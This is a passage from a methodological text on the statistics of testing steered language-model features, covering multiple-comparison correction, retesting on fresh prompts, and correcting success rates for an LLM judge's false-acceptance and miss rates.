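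The feature with the largest measured gain would be especially misleading. Suppose each of the 723 useless features has 390 steered outputs and its own 390 unsteered ones, and the true success rate is about 50% with or without steering. By chance alone, the top feature would appear to raise the success rate by about 11 percentage points.

One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so that a feature has to reach a significance level of 0.00007. Detecting a rise from 45% to 55% at that level takes about 1,150 outputs per condition for every feature, or more than 800,000 steered outputs in all. It takes fewer outputs to keep the 5% threshold and use fresh prompts to retest the features that pass. Of the 36 useless features that passed the first test, about two would pass the second, and a third test would probably remove those as well. The researcher should report the gain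 from the last test, because those outputs were not used to choose the feature.

### Correcting for a judge's errors

An LLM judge misses some successes and accepts some failures. Let s be the share of real successes it accepts and f the share of failures it wrongly accepts. If the true success rate is p, the judge will report

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The counts from the personality study illustrate the correction. Measured against the psychologists' verdicts, Qwen3 had an s of 74.6% and an f of 31.3%. It kept 39.6% of all candidates, so the corrected share is (39.6 − 31.3) / (74.6 − 31.3), or about 19%. This necessarily matches the psychologists' own figure of 138 out of 723, because the error rates come from the same features. The correction is useful when people rate a random sample of outputs and the judge rates the rest.

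Error rates from one task do not apply to another. He et al. reported a success rate of 12.3% for unsteered sentiment. Correcting that figure with Qwen3's error rates for personality features would give a negative success rate, which is impossible.

Even a fairly good judge makes a real effect look smaller. If the judge correctly flags 90% of outputs that have the target property (s) and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't (f), a rise from 45% to 55% appears as a rise from 46% to 54%, and the required sample grows from about 390 to 610 outputs per condition. With Qwen3's error rates for features, the required sample would be about 2,100 per condition.

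A judge whose errors change under steering is a more serious problem, because it can create an effect that isn't there. Suppose the true success rate stays at 45%, but steered text contains more of the words that the judge associates with praise, so the judge wrongly accepts 25% of failures instead of 10%. The measured success rate will then be 46% without steering and 54% with it. People therefore need to rate samples of both steered and unsteered outputs without knowing which is which, and the researcher needs to correct each condition's success rate using the judge's error rates for that condition. A sample of 200 failures would be enough to estimate a false-acceptance rate of 10% to within about 4 points.
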